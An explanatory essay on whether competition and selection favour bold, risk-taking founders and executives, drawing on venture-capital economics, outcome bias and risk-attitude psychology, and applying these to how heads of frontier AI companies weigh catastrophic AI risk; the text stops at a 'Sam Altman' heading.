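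Many people also want to be their own boss. In a 1992 American survey, over 21% of business owners gave this as their main reason for starting. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen calculated that for the median owner, with larger holdings given more weight, independence and other non-financial benefits would have to be worth 143% of the household's yearly income to make up for the missing 10 percentage points of return. They thought this might be reasonable, since many financial economists give up large sums to stay in universities. Bhandari and colleagues find that such motives matter less, because most of the money in self-employment goes to people who earn more than they would in a job.

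### Why venture capitalists welcome variance

Venture capitalists choose which would-be founders to fund, and they have good reason to choose bold ones, because a fund buys shares in many young companies and can't lose more than it paid for them.

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 companies. Nineteen fail and one returns a hundred times the investment, so the fund receives $100 million. Twenty safe companies that each doubled would have returned $40 million. The fund therefore prefers a company with a 5% chance of a hundredfold return to one that is certain to double, even though most founders of the riskier companies end up with nothing.

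A fund that backs 20 companies still takes a large risk. If each company has an independent 5% chance of becoming the big winner, the fund has a 36% chance of backing no winner (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 100 companies, that chance falls to about 0.6%. An investor who backs many companies can therefore welcome risks that would ruin the founder of any one of them.

Venture contracts can also encourage founders to take more risk after they raise money. When a company sells for a disappointing price, the investors usually get paid first. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that in 24% of the companies that reach a sale or stock-market listing, the founders as a group get nothing. If a sale today would only repay the investors, even a cautious founder gains nothing by selling and has a reason to gamble on a better result.

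The fund's strategy works only if the failures are largely independent. If a single cause makes all 20 companies fail, no winner is left to pay for the rest. And the strategy is good for anyone but the fund only if the losses fall on the people who chose to invest. Suppose each of the 20 companies also has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to outsiders who can't recover the money. The fund's $80 million profit stays the same, but the expected damage is $2 billion (20 × 0.01 × $10 billion).

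A catastrophe would break both conditions, because it would destroy the successful companies along with the one that caused it and kill people who never invested. Backing more companies raises the chance of a catastrophe as well as the chance of a hundredfold winner. If each of 20 companies had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

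People who work on AI safety disagree about whether their field needs bold founders. Some want to attract more of them, because the people most worried about catastrophe tend to be sceptical and cautious, and seldom start organisations. Others reply that safety founders should be risk-averse, because a safety organisation can do as much harm as good, so a funder can't assume that one great success will make up for the failures. They also cite the "unilateralist's curse". If many groups can each take a dangerous step alone, the group that most underestimates the danger is likely to take it, even if all the others think it unwise.

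Critics of this argument say that most safety startups could do little harm compared with the huge effort already going into building more powerful AI. That may be true of a small research group, and the critics accept that a new frontier AI company could be an exception.

### Which founders succeed?

In *The Science of Startups*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023) inferred founders' personalities from their Twitter posts and compared about 4,400 founders who had raised over $100,000 in venture capital with about 6,000 employees in jobs that founders rarely hold. A computer model told the two groups apart with 82.5% accuracy. The largest difference was in "adventurousness", which here means a liking for variety, novelty and starting new things. The founders also appeared less modest and more energetic.

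This comparison shows how funded founders differ from employees, but not why some founders do better than others. The difference may also partly reflect self-promotion, since modest tweets are unlikely to attract investors.

McCarthy and colleagues also looked for links between founders' personalities and success in a sample of 26,781 startups. They counted a startup as successful if it had listed on a stock exchange, bought another company or been acquired. Larger teams with more varied personalities did better, and companies whose founders combined a design-minded "hipster", a programmer and a salesperson were twice as likely to succeed. These findings don't show that a taste for risk helps, and the earlier meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues found no link between founders' risk tolerance and their firms' performance.

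### Can evidence change a leader's mind?

Better evidence can sway a leader who overestimates the chance of success, but not one who knows the odds and accepts them. Similarly, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen suggest that if founders are too optimistic, education may help them more than subsidised loans.

Grove and colleagues cite Camerer and Lovallo's conclusion that too many people keep entering a market when feedback is slow, infrequent and noisy. A founder can see every month whether customers are buying, but a developer who underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may learn about the mistake only from safety tests and near misses. An optimist can take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work.

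## Does competition promote lucky gamblers?

Even if the average founder is no bolder than a hired manager, the few who reach the top may be. Suppose 10,000 people found companies. Of these, 9,000 are cautious and each have a 0.1% chance of reaching the top of their industry. The other 1,000 are gamblers who stake everything on a long shot and each have a 2% chance. On average, nine cautious founders and 20 gamblers reach the top, so gamblers are 10% of the founders but 69% of the winners (20 of 29). Someone who looks only at the winners doesn't see the 980 gamblers who failed and may conclude that gambling works, a mistake called survivorship bias.

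The result depends on the gamblers being 20 times as likely to reach the top. Since there are nine cautious founders for every gambler, gamblers are a majority at the top only if they are more than nine times as likely to get there. If they were twice as likely, they would hold two of every 11 places at the top.

Nobody knows the true ratio for technology founders. The lack of a link between founders' risk tolerance and their firms' performance doesn't rule out a high one, because a gamble can leave average performance unchanged and still make extreme success more likely. Extreme success is what counts among startups. Of the companies funded by Y Combinator, the startup investor that Sam Altman used to run, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total value, according to Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*

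Leaders also have to stay at the top. Suppose the 29 winners go through three more rounds of competition. The gamblers keep staking everything and have a 50% chance of surviving each round, while the cautious leaders have a 95% chance.

| | Gamblers left | Cautious leaders left | Gamblers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reaching the top | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| After one round | 10 | 8.6 | 54% |
| After two rounds | 5 | 8.1 | 38% |
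| After three rounds | 2.5 | 7.7 | 24% |

Gamblers now lose their places at the top because they keep taking the kind of risks that got them there, although 24% is still more than twice their share of the original founders. How fast they disappear depends on whether a failure ends their career. If half of the gamblers who fail in each round find new backers and return to the top, gamblers still hold 52% of the places after three rounds. Some AI companies are also young and have had little time to go through such rounds. Dario Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk started xAI in 2023.

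### How many rivals does a gambler need?

*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) shows that whether winner-take-all contests weed out cautious people depends on the number of contestants. In the model, players compete in many separate groups. Each player inherits a preference for a particular lottery and draws a result from it. The player with the highest result has all the offspring in the group, and they inherit the same preference. Dekel and Scotchmer had in mind animals such as elephant seals, among which few males ever breed. In business, winners spread their habits through imitators and the companies they later fund.

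A lottery spreads if the players who choose it win more than their proportional share, which is 1/*m* for one player in a group of *m*.

One lottery in the paper pays 2.5 with probability ⅓ and 0.25 otherwise. It pays 1 on average (⅓ × 2.5 + ⅔ × 0.25), so it can be compared with a sure payment of 1. A lone gambler among cautious players wins whenever the 2.5 comes up, which has probability ⅓ however many rivals there are. If one cautious player faces *m*−1 gamblers, the cautious player wins only when all the gambles fail, which has probability (⅔)^(*m*−1).

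| Players | Proportional share | Lone gambler wins | Lone cautious player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 19.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 33% | 0.05% |

A gambler facing a single rival wins less than a fair share, and caution spreads. A lone gambler wins exactly a fair share among three players and more than a fair share among four. But a lone cautious player facing three gamblers also wins more than a fair share, so with four players neither type drives out the other. Gamblers win more than their share in every possible mix only when there are at least five players.

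In a two-player contest, how often a gamble beats its rival matters more than how widely its payoffs vary. Another of Dekel and Scotchmer's lotteries pays 1.5 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. It also averages 1, but it beats the sure payment two times out of three. The three options work like rock, paper, scissors, because the sure payment usually beats the 2.5 lottery, and the 2.5 lottery beats the 1.5 lottery five times out of nine.

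In a large enough group, the winner almost always has an extreme result, so the contest favours the lottery with the best chance of the very highest results, however bad its other results are. Dekel and Scotchmer call this property "tail dominance".

The results are weaker when everyone competes in one big contest instead of many separate groups. If gamblers and cautious players can both reach the highest possible score, somebody nearly always does, and which type wins is almost a matter of luck. Gamblers reliably take over a single large contest only if they can reach higher scores than cautious players can.

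Startups competing for venture capital resemble the large groups. Among thousands of companies, a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating all the cautious ones is far better than a proportional share. Frontier AI has only about five main contenders, so a lone gambler among them improves its chances only if its bet has more than a 20% chance of beating everyone else. A one-in-ten bet would help only if there were more than ten contenders. The contest between the AI companies therefore doesn't favour long shots, though it could favour a bet that is fairly likely to succeed. But several of these companies' leaders came up through the larger startup contest, which does favour long shots.

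Selection works less strongly against cautious people when there is room for many winners. *Risk and Evolution* (To, 1995) models people who choose between safe work and a risky investment, where the types who earn more become more common. If too many people invest, success pays less and the cautious catch up. Both types eventually survive, but only the risk-lovers invest. So even when selection doesn't eliminate cautious people, risk-lovers would still run the risky ventures.

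### When the best results show luck

So far the winners have differed in boldness. They may also differ in skill. When success makes further success more likely, the most successful may not be the most skilled, though people often assume they are.

Suppose 100 founders, half of them skilled, enter ordinary markets where skill decides the result. The 50 skilled founders make 10 million euros each and the others make 1 million each. Another 100 founders, again half of them skilled, enter markets where an early lucky break brings customers and money that attract still more customers and money. Ten of them get the break, five skilled and five unskilled, and each makes a billion euros. An investor looking for skill should choose the founders who made 10 million over the billionaires, because all of them are skilled and only half of the billionaires are.

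Jerker Denrell, who studies the role of chance in business, gives a similar summary of a 2012 paper he wrote with Chengwei Liu. When success makes further success more likely, the very highest performers are not the most skilled on average, because an extreme result mainly indicates that earlier success led to more. AI probably works partly like this, since an early success brings a company the money, chips and researchers it needs for its next model.

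Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, showed that a longer contest can favor the lucky over the skilled. They simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 1 or 0. Each firm drew its luck once, on entering the market, and its performance was always its skill plus that luck. In every period, the worst-performing 10% of firms dropped out and new ones replaced them.

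When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck had a "long tail", meaning enormous strokes of luck were fairly common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

This happens because surviving for longer takes a higher score. With the long-tailed luck in the simulation, a skilled firm is twice as likely as an unskilled one to score above 1, but only 1.11 times as likely to score above 10. To pass 10, the skilled firm needs nine points of luck and the unskilled firm needs ten, which is almost as likely. If luck follows a bell curve instead, a higher score is better evidence of skill, because a skilled firm is about three times as likely as an unskilled one to score above 1 and about 17 times as likely to score above 3.

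The paradox disappeared when firms drew new luck in every period. Because each period was then a new test, the share of skilled firms rose steadily, even with long-tailed luck. Denrell and colleagues also let each period's new luck add to what the firm already had, as reinvested profits do. The paradox then returned if enough firms dropped out in each period, with the share of skilled firms again rising and then falling.

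### Rewarding the outcome

Lucky gamblers would rise less often if investors and boards recognised their luck. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people can do this by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the patient lived and at −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts in both versions.

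Across seven such pairs, successful decisions scored 0.70 higher on average. The students rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons and the failure higher in 9%. In the rest they rated both the same, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count said no. Judging a decision by its result is called outcome bias. Twenty students is a tiny sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer et al., 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

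Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a good result can be a sign that the decision-maker knew something we don't. Their experiment ruled this out by telling the students the odds. Investors and boards seldom know the odds, so they are right to infer something from a founder's success, but they may infer too much from it.

Football offers a test outside the laboratory. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar, where a few centimetres decide whether the ball goes in. Of these shots, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*. Gauriot and Page compared scoring and non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of each other and found no difference in the players' skill. Yet journalists gave the lucky scorers much higher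 ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. The lucky goal helped up-and-coming players most, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked. If the same is true in business, luck would matter most early in a founder's career.

A lucky break can also change a career. The Conversation describes a study of young researchers in the Netherlands, in which those who narrowly won a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed out. The winners did not publish more than the others in the years after the award.

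Boards also reward executives for luck. In 2001 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that the pay of oil companies' chief executives rose as much for gains in company value caused by the oil price, which they don't control, as for other gains. Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, examined 78 American oil and gas companies from 1992 to 2016 and found that executives' pay rose by about 2% when oil prices rose by 10%. Pay rose more when prices went up than it fell when they went down, so executives were partly protected from bad luck. The link between pay and oil prices was stronger at companies with more insiders on the board.

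Davis and Hausman can't rule out more innocent explanations. For example, executives may have more work to do when the oil price is high. They also cite research showing that boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the whole industry is doing badly, so luck affects whether executives keep their jobs as well as how rich they get.

People are especially bad at noticing variance, or how widely results are spread. In *Distribution neglect in performance evaluations*, Awtrey, Thornley and colleagues (2021) asked people why some groups have more elite performers than others. A group can have more of them just because its results vary more, in which case it will usually have more failures too. But participants overwhelmingly assumed that the group with more elite performers was better on average, even when they saw the complete distribution. Someone who makes this mistake about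 the 29 winners will think that gamblers are better at business.

People also tend to forget how often a method would succeed by chance. In *Chance neglect in performance judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026), many of the 1,387 participants in China and the United States underestimated how often random guessing would correctly predict a baby's sex. Similarly, a bold strategy can look brilliant if people don't consider how many others tried it.

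### Promotion contests

Like founders, managers can rise through contests, because companies often choose a CEO from among them. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models how boards make that choice. In the model, an overconfident manager underestimates risk and so takes more of it, which makes that manager more likely to produce the group's best result and be promoted.

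Suppose one of five managers takes the 2.5 gamble from the earlier lottery example and the others take the sure 1. The gambler then gets the best result a third of the time instead of a fifth. The gambler may be as risk-averse as everyone else but mistakenly believe that the chance of winning is 80%. A promotion contest can therefore fill the top job with people who misjudge risk, even if they don't like risk any more than their rivals do.

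In Goel and Thakor's model, the board has good reason to accept some overconfidence in a chief executive, because it offsets the fear of risk that would otherwise lead them to pass up good investments. Too much overconfidence destroys value, and the board fires chief executives who have too much or too little. But the model also implies that overconfident chief executives spend too little on gathering information, which would be an alarming fault in someone deciding how much safety testing to do. The board also weighs only the company's losses, so it has no reason to correct a level of overconfidence that benefits shareholders but harms everyone else.

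*Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, a study that builds on this model, found that overconfident chief executives are disproportionately common in innovative industries. This fits the theory, but overconfident people may also be more likely to join innovative companies.

Even a company that only wants to find its most able employee may let early luck influence whom it selects. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) models a two-stage contest between two employees in which the company sees only who did better at each stage. The company's best policy is to give the winner of the first stage a head start in the second. An employee who expects this and believes he is the more able of the two works harder in the first stage, so winning it is a small sign of ability. The head start remains the best policy even when luck almost entirely decides the first stage. Early luck therefore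 often matters more than later luck, and its importance grows when competition for the top jobs is fiercer.

### Is repeated success evidence of skill?

One obvious reply is that anyone can get lucky once, but people who succeed repeatedly must be good at what they do.

Suppose one founder in five is skilled, and that skilled founders succeed with 30% of their companies while the others succeed with 10%. After one success, the chance that a founder is skilled rises from 20% to 43% (0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1)). After two successes in a row it is 69%, and after three it is 87%.

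But this assumes that the first success doesn't cause the second. A founder who has sold one company can pay for the next one, hire better people and get meetings with investors who would have ignored a beginner. If one success raised every founder's later chances to 30%, skilled or not, further successes would be no evidence of skill and the figure would stay at 43%. Denrell and colleagues found the same difference between luck that lasts and luck that firms draw afresh.

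Of the heads of the AI companies, Musk has the best claim to repeated success. He sold his first company, Zip2, in 1999, co-founded a company that became part of PayPal, then founded SpaceX and built Tesla into a major carmaker. If each of these four ventures had an independent 10% chance of success, one founder in 10,000 would succeed at all four by luck alone. They were not independent, because he used the money from each sale to pay for what came next. But money isn't enough to build a rocket that reaches orbit, and it is hard to believe that he succeeded in such different industries without unusual skill.

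Altman and Demis Hassabis each had a disappointing first company. Altman's location-sharing app, Loopt, never caught on, and he sold it in 2012. Hassabis's video game studio, Elixir, closed in 2005, five years before he co-founded DeepMind. Both men may well be highly skilled, but their careers show that an early failure doesn't always stop a founder from competing again. Mark Zuckerberg and Amodei each made their name as founders with a single company, so the argument from repeated founding doesn't apply to them.

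Skill doesn't rule out gambling either. A founder can be much better than others at building rockets and still take bets that most people would refuse. SpaceX's first three launches failed before the fourth reached orbit in 2008. A long record of success is evidence that a founder isn't the kind of gambler in the table above, who loses everything half the time, but the founder could also be a gambler with better odds.

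Past success is even weaker evidence that someone handles the risk of rare disasters well. Someone who took ten risks, each with an independent 5% chance of disaster, would have about a 60% chance of avoiding disaster every time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

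## Does boldness in business extend to risks of death?

The reply to the survival-stake argument depends on the assumption that people who gamble with money will also gamble with their own lives, and with everyone else's. That isn't obvious, since a founder who bets a company on a hunch may still be careful about physical danger. Some psychologists think people have a separate attitude to risk in each part of life. Others find a general willingness to take risks alongside these separate attitudes.

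### One attitude to risk or several?

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked 560 students at Ohio State University how likely they were to take risks such as driving home after three drinks, bungee jumping or cheating on an exam. The questions covered money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. In a later version with 357 students, the researchers split the money questions into investment and gambling. Students' willingness to risk their health and safety had almost no correlation with their willingness to take investment risks (0.04), but its correlation with their willingness to gamble was 0.44.

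The answer therefore depends largely on whether founding a company is more like investing or gambling. Weber and colleagues cite research by James March and Zur Shapira, who found that managers sharply distinguish the two. Managers believe they can improve their odds with skill and information, which gamblers can't do. Founders probably see their companies the same way. If so, the investment figure applies to them, and their boldness in business is almost no guide to how they treat physical danger.

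The researchers also classified 116 students as risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking in each of the five areas. None was risk-averse in all five, and four were risk-seeking in all five. These results are weaker evidence for separate attitudes than they seem, because four is far more than we would expect if the areas were unrelated. About one student in seven was risk-seeking in any given area, so the expected number would be about 0.01.

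A similar problem affects a figure in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006). Among 359 adults, 87% of the variation in risk-taking was between different areas of the same person's life, and only 13% was between people. But about half of that 87% comes from differences that nearly everyone shares, such as being more willing to disagree with an authority figure than to have an affair with a married person. Without these shared differences, roughly a third of the remaining variation would be between people.

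The best evidence for a general attitude to risk comes from *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017). In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were self-ratings, nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them played for money, and eight covered real habits such as smoking, drug use and gambling. The researchers then looked for a general factor, like the general intelligence that psychologists infer from scores on many different tests.

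The researchers found a general factor for risk-taking, along with seven specific factors for areas such as health, investment and driving. All eight factors together explained 31% of the variation in the answers, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of all the variation (0.31 × 0.61). Similar models of intelligence explain about 50%. But the general factor was stable. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their new scores on it had a correlation of 0.85 with their original ones.

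Someone who takes risks in one part of life is somewhat more likely to take them in another, but there are many exceptions. For example, Blais and Weber cite a study of bungee jumpers who could be quite cautious with money.

The behavioural tasks barely predicted real habits such as smoking, with an average correlation of 0.03, compared with 0.13 for self-ratings. Founders and managers differed clearly in their self-ratings but hardly at all in paid coin tosses. If such tasks don't predict who smokes, founders' choosing much as managers did is weak evidence that they treat deadly risks the same way. The correlation for self-ratings may be inflated, though, because participants also reported their own habits, and someone who likes to seem daring could exaggerate both.

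### Do daredevils see the danger?

Weber and colleagues also asked students how risky and how rewarding each activity seemed. For each student and each area of life, they then checked whether the student was more or less likely to do the activities that seemed riskier. Students were clearly more likely to do them in only three of 578 cases. Students who took more risks mostly thought the activities were safer or more rewarding than other students did.

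This suggests that much of what looks like a taste for danger comes from a belief that the danger is small. But that belief could also be an excuse for the behavior, because someone who often drives after drinking has a reason to call it safe.

The students also tended to rate the activities they found most rewarding as the least risky, with an average correlation of −0.46. In the real world, large rewards more often come with large risks. If AI developers think like these students, those who expect AI to cure most diseases will tend to underestimate its dangers, even if they don't like risk.

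### Chief executives who fly

Most of this evidence comes from students and other young adults, but Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, studied the chief executives of about 1,500 large listed companies between 1992 and 2009. They used American aviation records to identify 179 who had trained as pilots, and compared them with 2,931 who had not. Most of the pilots flew small planes as a hobby, which is over 30 times as dangerous per hour as driving a car. Steve Appleton, the chief executive of the chipmaker Micron, died in 2012 while flying a small plane.

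The pilots ran riskier companies:

- Their share prices swung more widely. The usual measure of yearly volatility was 3.2 percentage points higher than at similar companies, compared with an average of 38.8%.
- They had more debt. The difference was 2.5% of the company's assets, which is about 11% more debt than the median company had.
- They bought other companies more often. The odds of an acquisition in a given year were 33% higher.

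Investors didn't seem to think the pilots' acquisitions were worse than other people's. The pilots also scored no higher on a common measure of overconfidence, which suggests their boldness came partly from a taste for risk.

The study can't show that bold leaders make companies riskier, because a board that wants more acquisitions may look for a bold person to make them. This matters less here, since either explanation would link a leader's attitude toward physical danger with a taste for business risk.

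A more important problem is that the link is weak and we need to use it in reverse, to infer personal risk-taking from business decisions. About 5.8% of the chief executives were pilots. If the odds of an acquisition are 33% higher for pilots, learning that a company has just made an acquisition raises the chance that its chief executive is a pilot to 7.6% at most. A leader's bold business decisions are therefore only slight evidence of a dangerous hobby.

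Mark Zuckerberg, who heads a frontier AI company, would fit well in this study. In its annual report for 2023, Meta warned investors that he takes part in high-risk activities, such as combat sports and recreational flying, that could seriously injure or kill him.

### Disasters in childhood

Unlike becoming a pilot, living through a flood as a child is not a choice. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, studied 1,508 American chief executives and the natural disasters that struck their birth counties when they were between 5 and 15 years old. They grouped the executives by the disasters' death toll relative to the county's population.

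Companies whose leaders came from counties with a moderate number of disaster deaths had debt ratios 3.4% higher than those with leaders from counties with none. They also held less cash, made more acquisitions and were more likely to go bankrupt. Companies led by people from the counties with the most deaths showed the opposite pattern, with debt ratios 3.7% lower than the group with no deaths. Bernile and colleagues suggest that surviving a milder disaster makes people less sensitive to danger, while surviving a severe one makes them more careful.

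The researchers didn't know where the executives grew up, so they assumed that everyone had stayed in their county of birth. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Doesn’t Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (2016), their summary of the study, opens by comparing Steve Jobs, born in San Francisco, with Tim Cook, born in Mobile, Alabama. But Jobs spent most of his childhood further south, in Mountain View and Los Altos, and Cook grew up in Robertsdale, in the next county. Such errors would usually hide a real pattern rather than create a false one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers assigned each executive a random birth county.

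As with the pilots, boards may have chosen leaders to suit their plans. Still, the disasters are better evidence than the flying licences that experience of physical danger can affect how someone later runs a company. They also suggest that the effect depends on how severe the danger was. If adults respond to AI accidents in the same way, mild ones could make developers less careful. A severe accident might make them more careful, but only if it left survivors.

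### Risking other people's lives

The head of an AI company also takes risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them. A 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that people in experiments take slightly more risk for others than for themselves on average, although the difference varied between studies.

People seem to take more risk for others partly because they mind other people's losses less than their own. In a 2016 experiment with a random sample of Danes, Ola Andersson and colleagues found that people made the same choices for others as for themselves when they could only gain, but took more risk for others when they could also lose. Founders, who are a little less loss-averse than hired managers, might take even more risk when strangers bear the loss.

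People may be more protective when the danger is physical. In a 2013 study by Eric Stone and colleagues, participants making hypothetical decisions about physical safety chose more cautiously for a friend than for themselves. Friends are easier to care about than eight billion strangers, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who are careless with others' money will be careless with others' lives. None of these experiments closely resembles an AI catastrophe, in which the person choosing would die along with everyone else.

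### Would you let the driver jump the bridge?

Even a leader who honestly accepts a risk of death may have no right to impose it on others. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

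Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. Häggström admits that the release could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also put eight billion lives at stake instead of four. Nobody knew the odds, and the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't justify the release, just as a safe landing wouldn't have justified the taxi driver's jump.

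The best argument for accepting some risk of extinction from AI is that humanity isn't safe if it waits. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, argued in 2023 that many other things could wipe us out and that AI might save us from them. He said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, and proposed calling the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter".

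Suppose there is a 10% chance that something other than AI will wipe us out in the next century, and that safe advanced AI would halve that chance. If building the AI carries a 2% risk of extinction, the total risk falls from 10% to 6.9% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05). On these figures, building it would make us safer as long as the risk from AI was below about 5%, and the people exposed to that risk might agree to take it.

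This is a serious argument, but it compares building AI now with never building it. If waiting five years would cut the risk from AI from 2% to 1%, that reduction would outweigh the added risk from other dangers, which would be at most about half a percentage point. Häggström also thinks the present risk from AI is well above 10%, in which case building it now would exceed Aaronson's own limit.

He adds that a 2% limit can't apply separately to each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49% (0.98³⁵). The limit would have to cover all releases by all companies, so no single leader could decide how much of it to use.

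Aaronson's calculation also doesn't address who may accept the risk for everyone else. Häggström wants voters who understand the danger to decide, in elections where AI is a central issue. He doesn't claim that every person should have a veto, because that would block almost any large project.

### From business bets to catastrophe

Suppose a founder is bolder in business than 999 out of 1,000 people. If boldness in business and boldness about physical danger both follow bell curves, how bold we should expect that founder to be about physical danger depends on the correlation between the two.

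| Correlation | Where it comes from | A typical such founder takes more physical risks than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Investment and health risks among students | 55% of people |
| 0.20 | Average between two self-ratings in Basel and Berlin | 73% of people |
| 0.44 | Gambling and health risks among students | 91% of people |

The middle row seems the most reasonable guess, since founding a company has something in common with both investing and gambling. The true correlation could be higher, because measurement error makes correlations look weaker. It could also differ among the very boldest people, whom Frey and colleagues did not specifically recruit. If the middle row is right, more than a quarter of people would take more physical risks than this extraordinarily bold founder typically does.

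Risking extinction is even less like a business gamble than skydiving or smoking is. Nobody has measured whether founders are more willing than other people to accept a risk that everyone dies, and a dangerous hobby offers a thrill that a risk of extinction doesn't. A history of business gambles should make us slightly more worried that a leader would accept such a risk, but what they have given up to avoid serious harm to other people is better evidence.

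People can also accept such a risk without any history of gambling. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but those in charge weren't certain of it when they went ahead with the test.

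Häggström suggests that AI leaders keep building AI because they expect someone else to build it anyway, trust themselves more than their rivals, feel sure they can handle the risk and face commercial pressure. He doesn't mention a love of danger, and a cautious person could act on any of the reasons he gives.

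## What have the heads of frontier AI companies said about high-stakes bets?

Nobody is known to have measured how the heads of frontier AI companies feel about risk, so outsiders have to judge them by what they say and do. The plainest public statement of willingness to gamble with the world came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He never ran an AI company, but he invested about $500 million in Anthropic, mostly in 2022.

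### Double or nothing

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted the bet with some caveats, such as that the two Earths must not interact. When Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would end up with nothing, he replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

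If one Earth is worth 1, the average result of one round of this game is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. Every later round offers the same average gain, so a player who cares only about the average never has a reason to stop.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths after winning every round | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
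| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After 20 rounds, the average number of Earths has risen by almost half, but the chance that anyone is alive is about one in 700,000. The whole average comes from that one case, in which there are over a million Earths. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of Earths would refuse even the first round, because its expected utility is 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for not betting.

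Gamblers who play for money can avoid ruin by betting a little at a time, but a gamble on extinction stakes everything at once. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, recommends staking 2% of one's money on a 51% chance of doubling the stake (0.51 − 0.49), which always leaves some money for the next bet.

Bankman-Fried seems to have meant what he said. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified in 2023 that he would happily flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as winning made the world more than twice as good. FTX had collapsed by then, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

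No head of a frontier AI company is known to have endorsed Sam Bankman-Fried's view of high-stakes bets. Dario Amodei has said he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off Anthropic's board and give him non-voting shares, though Anthropic did take his investment.

### What odds do they give?

Few of the leaders have put a number on the danger. The clearest estimates come from Musk, Amodei and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

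| Who | Year | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | 5% to 50% | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation |
| Musk | 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

Only Legg's estimate is explicitly about extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean that everyone dies, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The difference matters for the survival stake, because a developer might live through a collapse. If one in five of the disasters Amodei has in mind would kill everyone, his 25% would imply a 5% chance of extinction.

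Even 5% is very high by ordinary engineering standards. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, which is 5,000 times lower. But a high estimate doesn't show that the person likes the odds, just as a doctor who expects one patient in four to die may be doing everything possible to save every patient.

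### Sam Altman

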